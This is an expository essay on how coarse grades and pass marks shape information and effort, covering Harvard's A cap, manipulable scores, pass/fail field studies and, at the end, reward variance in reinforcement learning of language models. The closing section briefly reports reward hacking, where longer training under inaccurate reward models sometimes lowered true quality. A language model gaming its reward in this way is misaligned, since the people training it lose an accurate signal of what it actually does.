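A grade can also mislead because it mixes the student's ability with the difficulty of the course. *Informative Grading Requires Cross-Course Comparability* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) proves that no single set of grade cutoffs can guarantee correct comparisons between students across a sufficiently varied curriculum. Suppose a student's score is ability minus difficulty, and every course gives an A from 80 points and a B from 70. A student of ability 82 gets an A in a course of difficulty 0, while a student of ability 84 scores 69 in a course of difficulty 15 and gets a C.

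In this model, such a reversal is possible whenever course difficulties differ by more than the width of a grade band. A smaller difference can also cause one if the two scores fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. For example, if the harder course had a difficulty of 5, the abler student would score 79 and get a B. Exact scores would also rank the two students wrongly. Coarse grades turn some of these wrong rankings into ties, but also many correct ones.

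If students were assigned to courses at random, higher grades would still indicate higher ability on average, under a further condition on how scores are distributed. But students choose many of their courses, and if the most able students choose the hardest ones, students with higher grades can be less able on average.

A full transcript can help if enough students take overlapping courses. If the same students score 15 points lower in one course than in another, an observer can estimate the difference in difficulty and correct for it. This requires grades that vary within each course, because if everyone gets an A in both, the transcript provides no evidence about which was harder.

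Harvard has had a version of this problem. *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences) reports that A's had come to make up two-thirds of letter grades, although the student handbook reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction". At that rate, two grades drawn at random are both A's 44% of the time, so the scale is much coarser in practice than its number of grades suggests. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share of A's in philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% a decade later.

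In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap the number of A's in each course at 20% of its undergraduates plus four, starting in fall 2027. A seminar of ten can award six A's, and a lecture course of 150 can award 34. The proposal in Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* was expected to reduce A's to about 35% of grades, so that two grades picked at random would both be A's only 12% of the time. But A-minuses are not capped, so many students may end up tied at A-minus instead.

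Gans and Kominers (a Harvard professor who took part in the university's debate) object that a cap makes the meaning of an A depend on who else takes the course. If all ten students in a seminar do work that would earn an A elsewhere, four of them must get a lower grade. *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, makes the same complaint about highly selective courses such as Mathematics 55. Gans and Kominers would rather universities target the average grade in each course and publish information about the course's difficulty.

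Their objection is sound, but Harvard had no working common standard to give up. Supporters of the cap called grade inflation a collective-action problem, which no instructor could fix alone. The faculty also voted to base honors on students' average percentile rank, which the university will not print on transcripts. Percentile ranks are much finer than letter grades, but they also depend on how strong a student's classmates are.

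Harvard instructors can avoid the grade cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. According to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026), some performance-based courses were considering dropping letter grades by October 2026, while others were adopting more concrete criteria. As in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, a more demanding scale can provide less information if those who would do badly on it can opt out.

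### Reacting less to scores that people can inflate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how strongly a decision-maker should react to a score that people can inflate. One of their applications is a college that wants to match merit scholarships to how well prepared students really are. The scholarship is β times the test score plus a constant, so β measures how sensitive it is to the score. Students differ both in preparation and in gaming ability, such as access to coaching for the test. In the simplest version,

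score = preparation + β × gaming ability.

A scholarship that is more sensitive to the score encourages more coaching, which makes the score a worse measure of preparation. Suppose one student has preparation 60 and no gaming ability, and so scores 60 under every rule, while another has preparation 55 and gaming ability 8. The table shows the second student's score under four rules. It also gives the average squared error of the scholarships across all students, as a share of the variance in preparation, calculated from Frankel and Kartik's formula. The calculation assumes that preparation and gaming ability are independent and have equal variance, and that the college corrects for the average amount of gaming.

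| Sensitivity β | How the college chooses it | Second student's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumes that nobody games | 63.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Keeps refitting the rule to new scores until it stops changing | 60.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Minimizes error, allowing for students' reactions | 59.7 | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the score | 55.0 | 1.00 |

The rule based on the assumption that nobody games the test does no better than ignoring the test. Refitting the rule removes most of the error, but the college does even better if it reacts to the scores slightly less than they seem to justify. A sensitivity of 0.68 makes the best use of the scores the college receives, so reducing it slightly would barely lower accuracy if the scores stayed the same. But the reduction also discourages some gaming, which makes the scores noticeably more informative.

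The college has to commit to this rule, because once students have taken the test under a sensitivity of 0.59, their scores would justify a sensitivity of 0.74 and the college would be tempted to switch. Competition makes restraint harder, because a small college that ignores useful information loses out to its rivals and does little to reduce coaching. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) finds that commitment also matters in repeated testing, where it can lead an evaluator to keep testing a candidate they would otherwise have already hired or fired.

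Frankel and Kartik's result depends on what the decision-maker values. If the ability to prepare for a test also predicts success at college, a college that cares enough about this ability should react more strongly to scores, not less. The result can also reverse if the college wants students to put in effort. In Frankel and Kartik's basic model, gaming doesn't reduce accuracy if everyone games equally, because the college can subtract the same amount from every score.

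### Real improvement and cheap substitutes

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) examines when a scoring rule can lead people to raise their scores through useful work. In its classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. An hour of studying adds 2 points to the test score and 2 to the homework score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score.

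Suppose each hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and homework score, while each hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone and each hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the final grade faster than studying. If the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test's weight is between one third and two thirds. The teacher can therefore encourage studying by giving both scores enough weight, even though studying is not the fastest way to improve either one.

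This stops working if cheating and copying become too easy. Suppose they add 5 points an hour. The student can then replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same scores and have 12 minutes left over. No choice of weights can prevent this. In general, the teacher can induce the student only to study if

(study's effect on the test / cheating's effect) + (study's effect on homework / copying's effect) ≥ 1.

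The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 4/5 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some monotone rule can induce a particular division of effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too. A monotone rule never lowers the grade for a better score and always leaves some way to raise the grade further.

A plain pass mark falls outside this definition, because a student who has already passed gains nothing from a better score. But the same comparison of effort applies. Suppose a student needs 12 points on the test and 12 on the homework to pass. In the first case, this takes six hours of studying or eight hours of cheating and copying, so a student who wants to save time will study. When cheating and copying are easier, they take only 4.8 hours, so the student will cheat and copy. A pass mark on the test alone would encourage cheating in both cases. In this example, which pieces of work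 count and how easily students can fake them matter more than how many grades the teacher uses.

### Smooth scores and cutoffs

The number of reward levels affects who games the score and by how much. Frankel and Kartik's solution makes the reward less sensitive to the score without making it coarser, since a scholarship that rises by 0.59 per point is still different at every score. With a pass mark, the whole reward depends on reaching a single score.

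For example, suppose students' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and raising a score by g points through gaming takes effort worth g²/400 of the full reward. If the reward rises in proportion to the score, each point is worth 1% of the full reward. Every student then games by 2 points, because a further point would take more effort than it is worth. With a single pass mark, only students less than 20 points below the mark gain by gaming.

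| Reward | Students who game | Most points gamed | Average points gamed, all students | Average cost, share of full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass mark | 20% | 20 | 2 | 6.7% |
| Four equal steps | 40% | 10 | 2 | 3.3% |
| Ten equal steps | 63% | 6.3 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Smooth score | 100% | 2 | 2 | 1.0% |

The average amount of gaming is the same under all four schemes, though this depends on the even spread of scores and the particular cost formula. The pass mark concentrates the gaming on a few students, who each do much more of it and spend more effort per point. Gaming also makes the grades lose more information under the pass mark, because a student who deserved 41 gets the same grade as one who deserved 95. Under the smooth score, everyone gains the same 2 points, so the students are still ranked correctly.

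The comparison changes under other assumptions about the effort gaming takes. If gaming also requires a fixed effort worth 2% of the reward, such as finding a way to cheat, nobody games the smooth score, but students up to almost 20 points below the pass mark still cheat to reach it. If students can instead add at most 2 points, with almost no effort, everyone does so under the smooth score but only 2% do under the pass mark. Coarse grades are therefore better at limiting small, easy tricks, while smooth scores are better at discouraging tricks that take more effort. Graders can also respond to cutoffs. *Assessments in Education* (2022) reviews evidence that some exam scores were moved across important cutoffs.

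A decision-maker who must either accept or reject each candidate can respond to gaming by raising the pass mark. In the example, suppose a college wants to admit students whose true score is at least 60. If it sets the pass mark at 80, students with true scores from 60 to 80 game the test to reach it, while those below 60 find this not worthwhile. The college then admits exactly the students it wants. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) calls this productive falsification and shows that the best tests rely on it when gaming is hidden.

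If gaming is easier, the required pass mark may be higher than the scale allows. Suppose each point gained by gaming takes effort worth 2% of the reward, so that students would game by up to 50 points. The college would then need a pass mark of 110. In this example, Perez-Richet and Skreta's solution is to set the mark at 100 and give students who score just under 60 without gaming some chance of admission. A student at 59 would get in 18% of the time, one at 55 would get in 10% of the time, and one at 50 never would. These chances are just high enough that gaming isn't worth the effort for students below 60.

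This method selects accurately but burdens deserving students, since everyone from 60 to 99 has to game to be sure of a place. It also assumes that the college knows how hard gaming is and that the difficulty depends only on the scores. In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming ability varies from person to person and is private. With a high pass mark, the college would then reject a well-prepared student who can't or won't game, and admit a weaker one who games easily.

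In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, the best test needs only two grades when the decision-maker can't observe gaming, but more grades can help when the decision-maker can detect how much gaming has occurred. Gaming makes a good grade weaker evidence of quality. With several passing grades, more of them lose their value as gaming increases, which discourages each further bit of gaming. In an earlier version of the paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2018) derived a best test with one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades, but found that a test with only three grades also performed well.

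## Field studies of pass/fail grading and grade cutoffs

Economic models differ on whether coarse grades make students work more or less, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what students want. Economists have studied how real students respond when colleges change their grading scales. Researchers have also looked for unusual behaviour near pass marks and grade boundaries, both among students and among their teachers and graders.

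### First-semester grades at Wellesley College

In fall 2014 Wellesley College, a selective women's college in Massachusetts, made all courses pass/fail for first-semester students. It wanted them to explore unfamiliar subjects, including the mathematical sciences, where women are under-represented, and it hoped fewer would take leave or drop out. Transcripts showed a pass for a D or better and a fail for an F. Instructors still recorded letter grades, which the college shared privately with each student. Researchers could therefore compare the letter grades students earned under this policy with those earned when letter grades counted.

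*Making the (Letter) Grade* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2024) estimated the effect with a regression discontinuity in time, which fits the trends in grades before and after a policy begins and measures the jump between them at the start date. First-semester grades fell by 0.13 grade points, or 23% of a standard deviation. This is equivalent to about two in five grades dropping by one step, such as from a B+ to a B.

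The weakness of this design is that anything else that changed at Wellesley in fall 2014 could have caused the same jump. *How incentives change when a university switches to pass/fail grading* (2023), an economist's commentary on the working-paper version, quotes the checks that Butcher and colleagues made on their sample of 38,214 grades from 2004 to 2019. First-semester students had moved into science courses, where grades are lower, but this explained less than 0.01 of the 0.13 points. Worse teaching also seemed an unlikely cause. Controlling for indicators of teaching quality barely changed the estimate, and first-semester students' grades fell relative to those of older students in the same courses, whose letter grades still counted. Butcher and colleagues also ruled out that instructors had begun to apply different standards to first-semester students.

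The within-course comparison is the most convincing of these checks because it also accounts for any event that affected the whole college. It may overstate the gap somewhat if instructors grade partly on a curve, since weaker work by the newcomers would then raise the older students' grades.

Butcher and colleagues concluded that students had probably worked less, but had no direct measure of effort. They noted that course evaluations did not change, and argued that students who had worked just as hard as before for lower grades would have given worse ones. The commentary doubts this argument, with some reason, because a student may not resent a low grade that will never appear on a transcript. In a 2017 faculty survey, instructors gave examples of first-semester students attending and preparing less. Attendance records would have been better evidence because, as the commentary notes, instructors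 may infer low effort from low grades.

The policy had no clear effect on students' cumulative grade averages, which leave out pass/fail courses. Students apparently returned to their usual performance once letter grades counted again, and working less in the first semester did not noticeably hold them back. These averages are a limited test of how much students learned that semester, because many later courses do not build on first-semester material.

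The pass mark at Wellesley was also very low. The figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.57 grade points, so a student who usually earned a B+ was about four standard deviations above the D needed to pass. Few students can have been close enough to failing for the pass mark to motivate them. The result is good evidence about what happens when almost everyone is sure to pass, but a college that required a B+ to pass might have seen quite different results.

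Wellesley's students received the same feedback as before, so a lack of information can't explain the fall in their grades. Pass/fail grading may have another drawback when it also hides letter grades from students. York University's *Varying Outcomes of Pass and Fail Grading* quotes research in which students who expected a graded test became better at judging their own performance than students who expected a pass/fail one.

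### Which courses students choose

For one semester, Wellesley's students responded to the policy as the college had hoped, shifting towards science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) courses with lower average grades. But Butcher and colleagues found no increase in their engagement with STEM in later semesters.

*Degrading the Grade* (2026) reviews two other policies whose effects support the idea that students avoid strict courses when letter grades count. When Cornell University put the median grade of each course online, students moved into leniently graded courses, and this shift accounted for about 45% of the subsequent rise in grades. Wellesley itself had earlier capped the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses at a B+. Departments that had graded generously complied, and their enrollments fell.

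More women took a first mathematics course at one university in spring 2020, when it temporarily switched everyone to pass/fail grading. Burstein (2022), in *Stanford studies show benefits of forgoing traditional grading during pandemic*, reports this finding from Monique Harrison's doctoral research, which gives the university the pseudonym "Western University". About 75 women had enrolled in a first mathematics course the previous spring, and more than 100 did in 2020, while the number of men fell slightly. Women's enrollment had been growing more slowly before 2020. Students told Harrison that pass/fail grading was a major reason for their choice, and some said they were less apprehensive without a curve. But courses also moved online that spring, and a computer scientist at Harrison's thesis defence asked how much of the change was due to that. The interviews make grading a plausible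 cause, but they don't show how much of the increase it explains.

*Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)* (Floyd, Lee and Tomar, 2022) found a similar pattern among MBA students. Some highly ranked business schools do not allow these students to tell employers their grades. Students under these policies took harder courses and did more extracurricular activities.

These results help explain why Wellesley's gain did not last. Letter grades counted again from the second semester, and STEM courses were still graded more strictly than others, so students again had a reason to avoid them. One semester in which grades did not count apparently did not give many students enough interest in science to outweigh that reason.

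### Separating the number of levels from the stakes

In most studies of pass/fail grading, the effect of having fewer grades is hard to separate from the effect of lower stakes, meaning how much a student gains in the outside world by doing better. Replacing letter grades with a pass usually reduces both. At Wellesley, an A instead of a B had raised the average that employers and graduate schools would see, but after 2014 a first-semester A had no effect on that average. The students may have worked less because the scale had only two levels, because the courses no longer counted towards their average, or both.

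A college would have to keep the stakes the same to isolate the effect of the number of grade levels. For example, it could count a pass as 4 points and a fail as 0 in the grade average, and set the pass mark high enough that many students could miss it. None of the studies described here did this, but a few changed the stakes and the levels in other combinations.

The MBA policies change the stakes without making grades coarser, because students can still earn the full range of grades but employers may not learn them. Floyd and colleagues found that non-disclosure reduced students' effort in a given course by about 4.9%, relative to comparable students not subject to the policy. A fall in effort after a switch to pass/fail is weak evidence against coarseness itself, because hiding fine grades has a similar effect. Non-disclosure also weakened the link between students' grades and the employers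 they attracted, and graduates left their first employers sooner. The earlier departures may reflect poorer matches, as models of sorting would predict.

Medical schools offer the opposite case, where courses became pass/fail but students still took a finely scored exam. Bloodgood, Short and colleagues (2009), in *A Change to Pass/Fail Grading in the First Two Years...*, compared a University of Virginia class that received letter grades in its first two years with one that was graded pass/fail. The pass/fail class reported better well-being in each of its first three semesters. The two classes did not differ significantly in course performance, attendance, clerkship grades, national licensing exam scores or success in getting residency places.

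Virginia's students had strong reasons to learn the material however their courses were graded, because hospitals used licensing exam scores when choosing residents. The first part of that exam has been pass/fail since 2022, so a medical school that dropped letter grades today might get a different result. The study also compares only two classes at one school, and the classes may have differed in ways unrelated to grading.

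An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University made the marks for individual assignments coarser but kept letter grades for the course. *Teaching As Research @Scale*, from the university's Eberly Center, describes the experiment, which used specifications grading. Each assignment is marked satisfactory or not, and the course grade depends on how many or which assignments are satisfactory. In one example, an A requires four satisfactory essays, ten quizzes and a project, while a B requires three essays and eight quizzes.

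Nine instructors taught the same course twice between fall 2023 and spring 2025, once with specifications grading and once with ordinary points. The researchers chose the order at random, and the instructors kept content and assignments the same. Of the 661 students, 343 had specifications grading and 318 had points. Performance on the targeted assessments did not differ significantly after adjusting for students' grade averages (p = 0.29), and neither did the distribution of course grades (p = 0.07). Motivation and stress did not differ either. Students preferred points on four survey questions. With points, they found it clearer how the instructor graded assignments and how they had earned their course grade, felt more control over that grade, and were more likely to think it reflected what they had learned.

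This is a better test of coarseness than most, since the course grade mattered as much as before. But it is less sensitive than the number of students suggests. The test of performance has 379 degrees of freedom, which implies that it covered only about 380 students. If they were split evenly, a fall as large as the one at Wellesley would be statistically significant only about 60% of the time, or somewhat more often after adjusting for earlier grades. The instructors were also using the method for the first time, and more practised ones might set better requirements.

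| Setting | Number of levels | Stakes for the student | Effort or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellesley, first semester | Letters became pass/fail on transcripts | Much lower | Grades fell by 23% of a standard deviation |
| MBA programs | Unchanged | Lower, because employers can't see grades | Effort fell by about 4.9% |
| Virginia medical school | Letters became pass/fail in courses | Still high, because of licensing exams | No significant difference |
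| Carnegie Mellon | Points became two levels on assignments, letters kept for courses | Unchanged | No significant difference |

In these four cases, effort or performance fell where the stakes fell, and did not clearly fall where the stakes stayed high. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that the loss of stakes did more harm at Wellesley than the loss of levels, because the settings differ in many other ways, including the students' ages and how the researchers measured effort.

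The University of Michigan may run a larger version of the Wellesley experiment. Its *LSA First-Semester Grade Covering Pilot Program* (2026) describes a plan to show only "pass" or "no credit" on transcripts for first-semester students in the College of Literature, Science, and the Arts, starting in fall 2027. The college paused the plan on September 28, 2026, after university leaders asked for more discussion. The college enrolled about 3,500 first-year students in fall 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *University of Michigan axes letter grades to curb freshman 'mental health crisis'* (2026). The university would keep a record of the letter grades, and its business and engineering colleges would not change their grading, so researchers would have both a measure of performance and a comparison group. They still could not separate the effect of fewer grade levels from the effect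 of lower stakes, because covered grades would not count towards students' averages. Barnard College, which made its first-year experience courses permanently pass/fail in 2022, plans a follow-up evaluation in 2027–28.

### Students who can choose a pass instead of a letter

During the pandemic, many universities let students choose, for each course, whether to keep a letter grade or replace it with a pass. These choices are evidence about sorting because they show which students want an observer to know less about them.

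Standard economic theory implies that very few students will hide their grades. If employers treat every hidden grade as the average of the hidden grades, students with the best hidden grades will do better by revealing them. This lowers the average of the grades still hidden, so students with the next best grades reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst grades are hidden.

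In *Blind Disclosure*, Kolb, Pease and colleagues (2023) developed a model in which some students still choose a pass over a letter grade because they have to decide before they know the grade. A student who expects a B but could get a C may prefer the certainty of a pass. In the model, students keep the letter only if their expected grade is above a cutoff, and fewer keep it when grades are harder to predict.

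Kolb and colleagues compared these predictions with students' choices at Indiana University in spring 2020. Their *Online Appendix to “Blind Disclosure”* (2021) describes a main sample of 46,515 course grades from 23,717 students in 778 courses. They estimated each student's final grade from their score on May 2, shortly before the end of the course, and measured uncertainty by the typical error of these estimates, which was about 3.5 points out of 100 in the median course.

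The grade a student could expect in a course explained about 27% of the variation in who kept the letter grade, while the student's overall grade average explained only about 3%. The decision to hide a grade thus depended more on doing badly in that course than on being a weak student overall. Among courses taken by the same student, and controlling for the expected grade, each extra point of uncertainty reduced the chance of keeping the letter by about 0.7 percentage points. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of uncertainty would reduce it by nearly 4 percentage points. The effect is real but small, and because the study measures only disclosure, it can't show whether the option made students work less.

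In a simpler case, students in one course could take a pass based on their work during the semester or sit a final exam for a numerical grade. *Learning and evaluation without access to schools during COVID-19* (2021) reports that 113 of the 337 students took the pass, most commonly with an interim grade of 8 out of 10. Of the 163 who sat the exam, 136 already had a 9 or a 10, much as Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certification model would predict. But students who took the pass also had no exam to prepare for, so some of those with an 8 may have been avoiding work rather than hiding a grade.

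The University of Arizona (2020) concluded that its students had used the pass/fail option strategically. Students chose it nearly 26,000 times in spring 2020. Lower-division courses accounted for 63% of those choices but only about 25% of the courses offered the previous spring. Large courses where at least a fifth of students usually got a D, failed or withdrew accounted for 25% of the choices but only about 1% of the courses. This comparison overstates how selective students were, because a lecture course with 300 students counts as one course but has 300 students who might choose pass/fail.

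People also differ in how readily they use this option. Exley, Fisman and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Optional Policies and the Gender Concealment Gap*, found that women at two universities were less likely than men to conceal grades, especially grades that would lower their averages. Men therefore gained more from the policy. When students choose how coarse their grades are, their transcripts partly reflect their willingness to hide bad results, and an employer who compares averages will mistake some of that willingness for ability.

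### Students near a grade boundary

A few extra points matter most near a grade boundary, so researchers can test incentives within a single course, where all students have the same teacher, exam and grading scale.

Oettinger (2002), in *The Effect Of Nonlinear Incentives On Performance*, studied introductory economics classes at the University of Texas at Austin that used fixed grade cutoffs. His model predicts that students who care about grades will finish just above the cutoffs if luck does not affect their scores too much, and the data supported this. Students' distance from a cutoff before the final exam also helped predict their score on it, after controlling for their earlier performance. Grant and Green (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Thresholds*, put this modest effect at one percentage point on the final exam on average and three at most.

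Scores can bunch above a grade boundary for reasons other than effort. Students who score just below an A may ask for their exam to be reviewed, and instructors may round their scores up. In the Indiana data, more than half of the scores from 89.9 to just under 90 became an A-minus. Final exam scores are better evidence of effort, because graders have less reason to adjust an exam based on a student's distance from the boundary before they add up the course total.

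Grant and Green looked for the same effects at two less selective Texas universities and did not find them. They used records from five instructors, each of whom had taught more than 650 students in the data and set cutoffs at 90, 80, 70 and 60. If students worked to get just over a boundary, the lowest two points of each ten-point band should contain clearly more than the 20% or so of final averages expected otherwise. They never did for the four instructors whose results are reported in detail. Students just below a boundary did no better on the final than the overall trend predicted. Grant and Green tested five predictions about how students respond to boundaries and rejected them all.

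Both studies' findings may be correct for their own students. Oettinger's students were stronger academically, and their final exam made up 40% of the course grade, compared with about a quarter in most of Grant and Green's courses. To raise the course average by one point, a student needed 2.5 extra points on Oettinger's final, but about four on the final in most of Grant and Green's courses. Neither study had data on how much students studied, so neither can show whether those who failed to improve had tried.

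Random error also weakens the incentive to study near a cutoff, because a student's chance of getting the higher grade rises gradually over several points instead of jumping at the cutoff. Grant and Green estimate that if a course grade rests on 200 multiple-choice questions, a typical C student's average has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A student who deserves a 78 would get a B by luck about a quarter of the time, and one who deserves an 82 would miss it about as often. Reducing the standard deviation to one point would require nine times as many questions.

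The people who introduced letter grades in the United States were not trying to make students work harder, so weak incentives at grade boundaries would not have troubled them. As Grant and Green recount, Harvard replaced percentages with five broad groups in the 1880s partly because it wanted less competition for marks. Schools also moved from percentages to broader grades after 1912, because the researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Charles Elliott had shown that teachers gave very different percentages to identical papers. The marks spread over at least 34 points in English and as many as 67 in mathematics.

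### How a letter changes later choices

A grade cutoff can also affect students after the course ends, because students with almost the same score receive different letters. *Grade Sensitivity and the Economics Major at a Women's College* (McEwan, Rogers and Weerapana, 2021) compared Wellesley students just above and just below letter cutoffs in introductory courses. Those just above were 18 percentage points (50%) more likely to major in economics, which implies rates of about 54% above the cutoff and 36% below it.

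A comparison like this is reliable only if students land on one side of the cutoff or the other by chance. Owen (2021), in *Ahead of the Curve*, points out that a student who cares more about economics may study harder to reach the next letter grade or argue for a better mark, and would be more likely to choose the major anyway. Owen therefore used a change in grading policy instead. In 2016, the economics instructors at a large Midwestern university agreed to raise grades in their introductory courses so that at least 35% of students would get a grade in the A range, up from 25%. A student at the 74th percentile, who would have received a B+ under the old curve, would get at least an A-minus under the new one.

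Among 11,836 students, receiving a letter grade one step higher for the same rank raised the chance of taking the next economics course by 2.6 percentage points, of majoring in economics by 1 point, and of majoring in business by 2.4 points. These effects are much smaller than the one at Wellesley, and Owen cites two other comparisons at letter cutoffs that found no effect on choice of major. Some of the effect may come from the university's entry rule for the economics and business majors, which required at least a C in introductory economics, rather than from students' psychological response to the grade.

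Still, the positive results fit the assumption in Micha and colleagues' model that students respond to the letter grade as well as the underlying score, so a coarse grade can exaggerate a trivial difference between scores on either side of a cutoff.

### Schools and teachers near a pass mark

Pass marks also affect teachers. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2001 US federal law, authorities judged schools largely by the number of pupils who reached a set proficiency standard. If the standard is 60 points, raising a pupil from 58 to 61 improves the school's result, but raising a pupil from 30 to 45 does not.

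Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, studied test scores in Chicago, which introduced a local accountability system in 1996 and came under the federal one in 2002. They compared fifth graders whose test results had consequences for their schools to earlier pupils with similar past scores who took the same test when little depended on it. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did not gain in either subject, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. Results for sixth graders after the 1996 reform also suggested that the level of the standard determined which pupils teachers spent time on.

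The gains are consistent with teachers concentrating on pupils close to the standard, but Neal and Schanzenbach inferred this from scores and did not observe lessons. Their comparison also has the pass/fail studies' problem in reverse, because the stakes for Chicago's schools rose from low to high at the same time as the pass mark became important. The results do not show what the same pressure would have done if the authorities had judged schools by average scores, which would have given some credit for a pupil's progress from 30 to 45. They do show that the pupils furthest below a coarse target may not share in the gains it produces.

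Teachers can also change the score itself. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined New York's Regents exams, which students must pass to graduate from high school. For many years, teachers at a student's own school marked the exams and could re-mark any that fell just short. The distribution of scores had a gap just below the important cutoffs and a spike at or just above them. Dee and colleagues compared this distribution with the smooth curve expected without interference, and estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs.

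This method estimates how many scores teachers changed but can't identify which ones, and the spike doesn't show why teachers changed them. Dee and colleagues found little sign that pressure on schools or bonuses for teachers were responsible, and thought it more likely that teachers wanted to help students who had narrowly failed. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points, perhaps because some students went on without having learned the basics.

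The manipulation disappeared after New York barred schools from re-marking exams that fell just short of passing and then moved the marking away from students' own schools. A coarse cutoff had given teachers a reason to change scores, but the reforms ended the practice without making the scale finer or removing the pass marks and their consequences for students.

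## Mathematical results on learning from coarse and fine rewards

A language model trained by reinforcement learning learns only from the rewards of answers it has already written. Unlike a student, it usually isn't told where the pass mark is, so it can't work towards one it has never reached. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group, and coarse rewards make such ties more common.

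### How often pass/fail rewards produce an update

Suppose a model passes a test with probability p and writes eight independent answers. All eight pass with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The chance that the group contains both passes and failures, so that training can learn from it, is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

For larger groups, the group size replaces the 8.

| Pass rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
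|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model passes 95% of the time is as likely to produce a tie as one it passes 5% of the time. Sampling more answers per prompt makes ties less likely, but it takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 1%, a group needs 69 answers to have an even chance of containing at least one pass and one failure.

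Partial credit makes ties much rarer. Suppose a task has two requirements, and 1% of answers meet both, 40% meet one and 59% meet neither. If the reward is pass/fail and requires meeting both, 8% of groups of eight answers have mixed rewards. If meeting one requirement earns half a point, 98% of groups do. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide, therefore recommends partial credit when a model's reward is stuck at zero. But still only 8% of groups contain a fully correct answer, so most of the extra updates just teach the model to meet one requirement instead of none.

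### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A group can be uninformative without being completely tied. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow whenever the rewards of a model's likely answers differ little. The paper measures these differences by the variance of the reward, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly drawn answers. For a pass/fail reward of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at a pass rate of 1%.

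Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer. Lowering the pass rate on every prompt from 50% to 1% roughly triples it. The actual time can be much longer, since the theorem provides only a lower limit. It applies both to the reward used in training and to the true quality of the answers.

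Each answer pushes the parameters in proportion to how far its reward is from the average, so if all the rewards are close to the average, all the pushes are weak. Razin and colleagues also show that when the variance of the rewards is low, the size of the update can't grow quickly, which rules out training that starts slowly and then speeds up.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, but accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write a poor, a fair or a good answer. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is only about 0.00007. One that scores them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 ranks the poor answer above the fair one, but the variance of its scores is about 0.13. Training with the less accurate reward model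 could raise the language model's quality much faster, because that reward model scores the good answer far above the other two.

A coarse reward can have a higher variance than a fine one. The eight scores in the first section's example have a variance of 0.04 when divided by ten to lie between 0 and 1. A pass/fail reward with a pass mark of 7 has a variance of 0.23, because it moves every answer to one end of the scale. With a pass mark of 9 the variance is 0.11, and with a pass mark of 10 it is zero. A coarse reward can therefore give a strong signal, but only if the pass mark suits the answers that the model currently writes. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models in general: the reward model that is best for one language model can make another learn very slowly.

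They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a separate high-quality reward model standing in for true human preferences. They trained five reward models, which correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward, which kept its ranking perfect but reduced its variance to 0.11. The true reward rose significantly more slowly under the compressed model than under the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the inaccurate models worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

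After one pass, the reward models' variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while their accuracy on the model's own answers correlated at −0.28. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to make learning slow. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In another experiment, with four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. High variance speeds up learning but doesn't ensure that the model learns the right thing, and a reward model can also create variance by scoring equally good answers differently.

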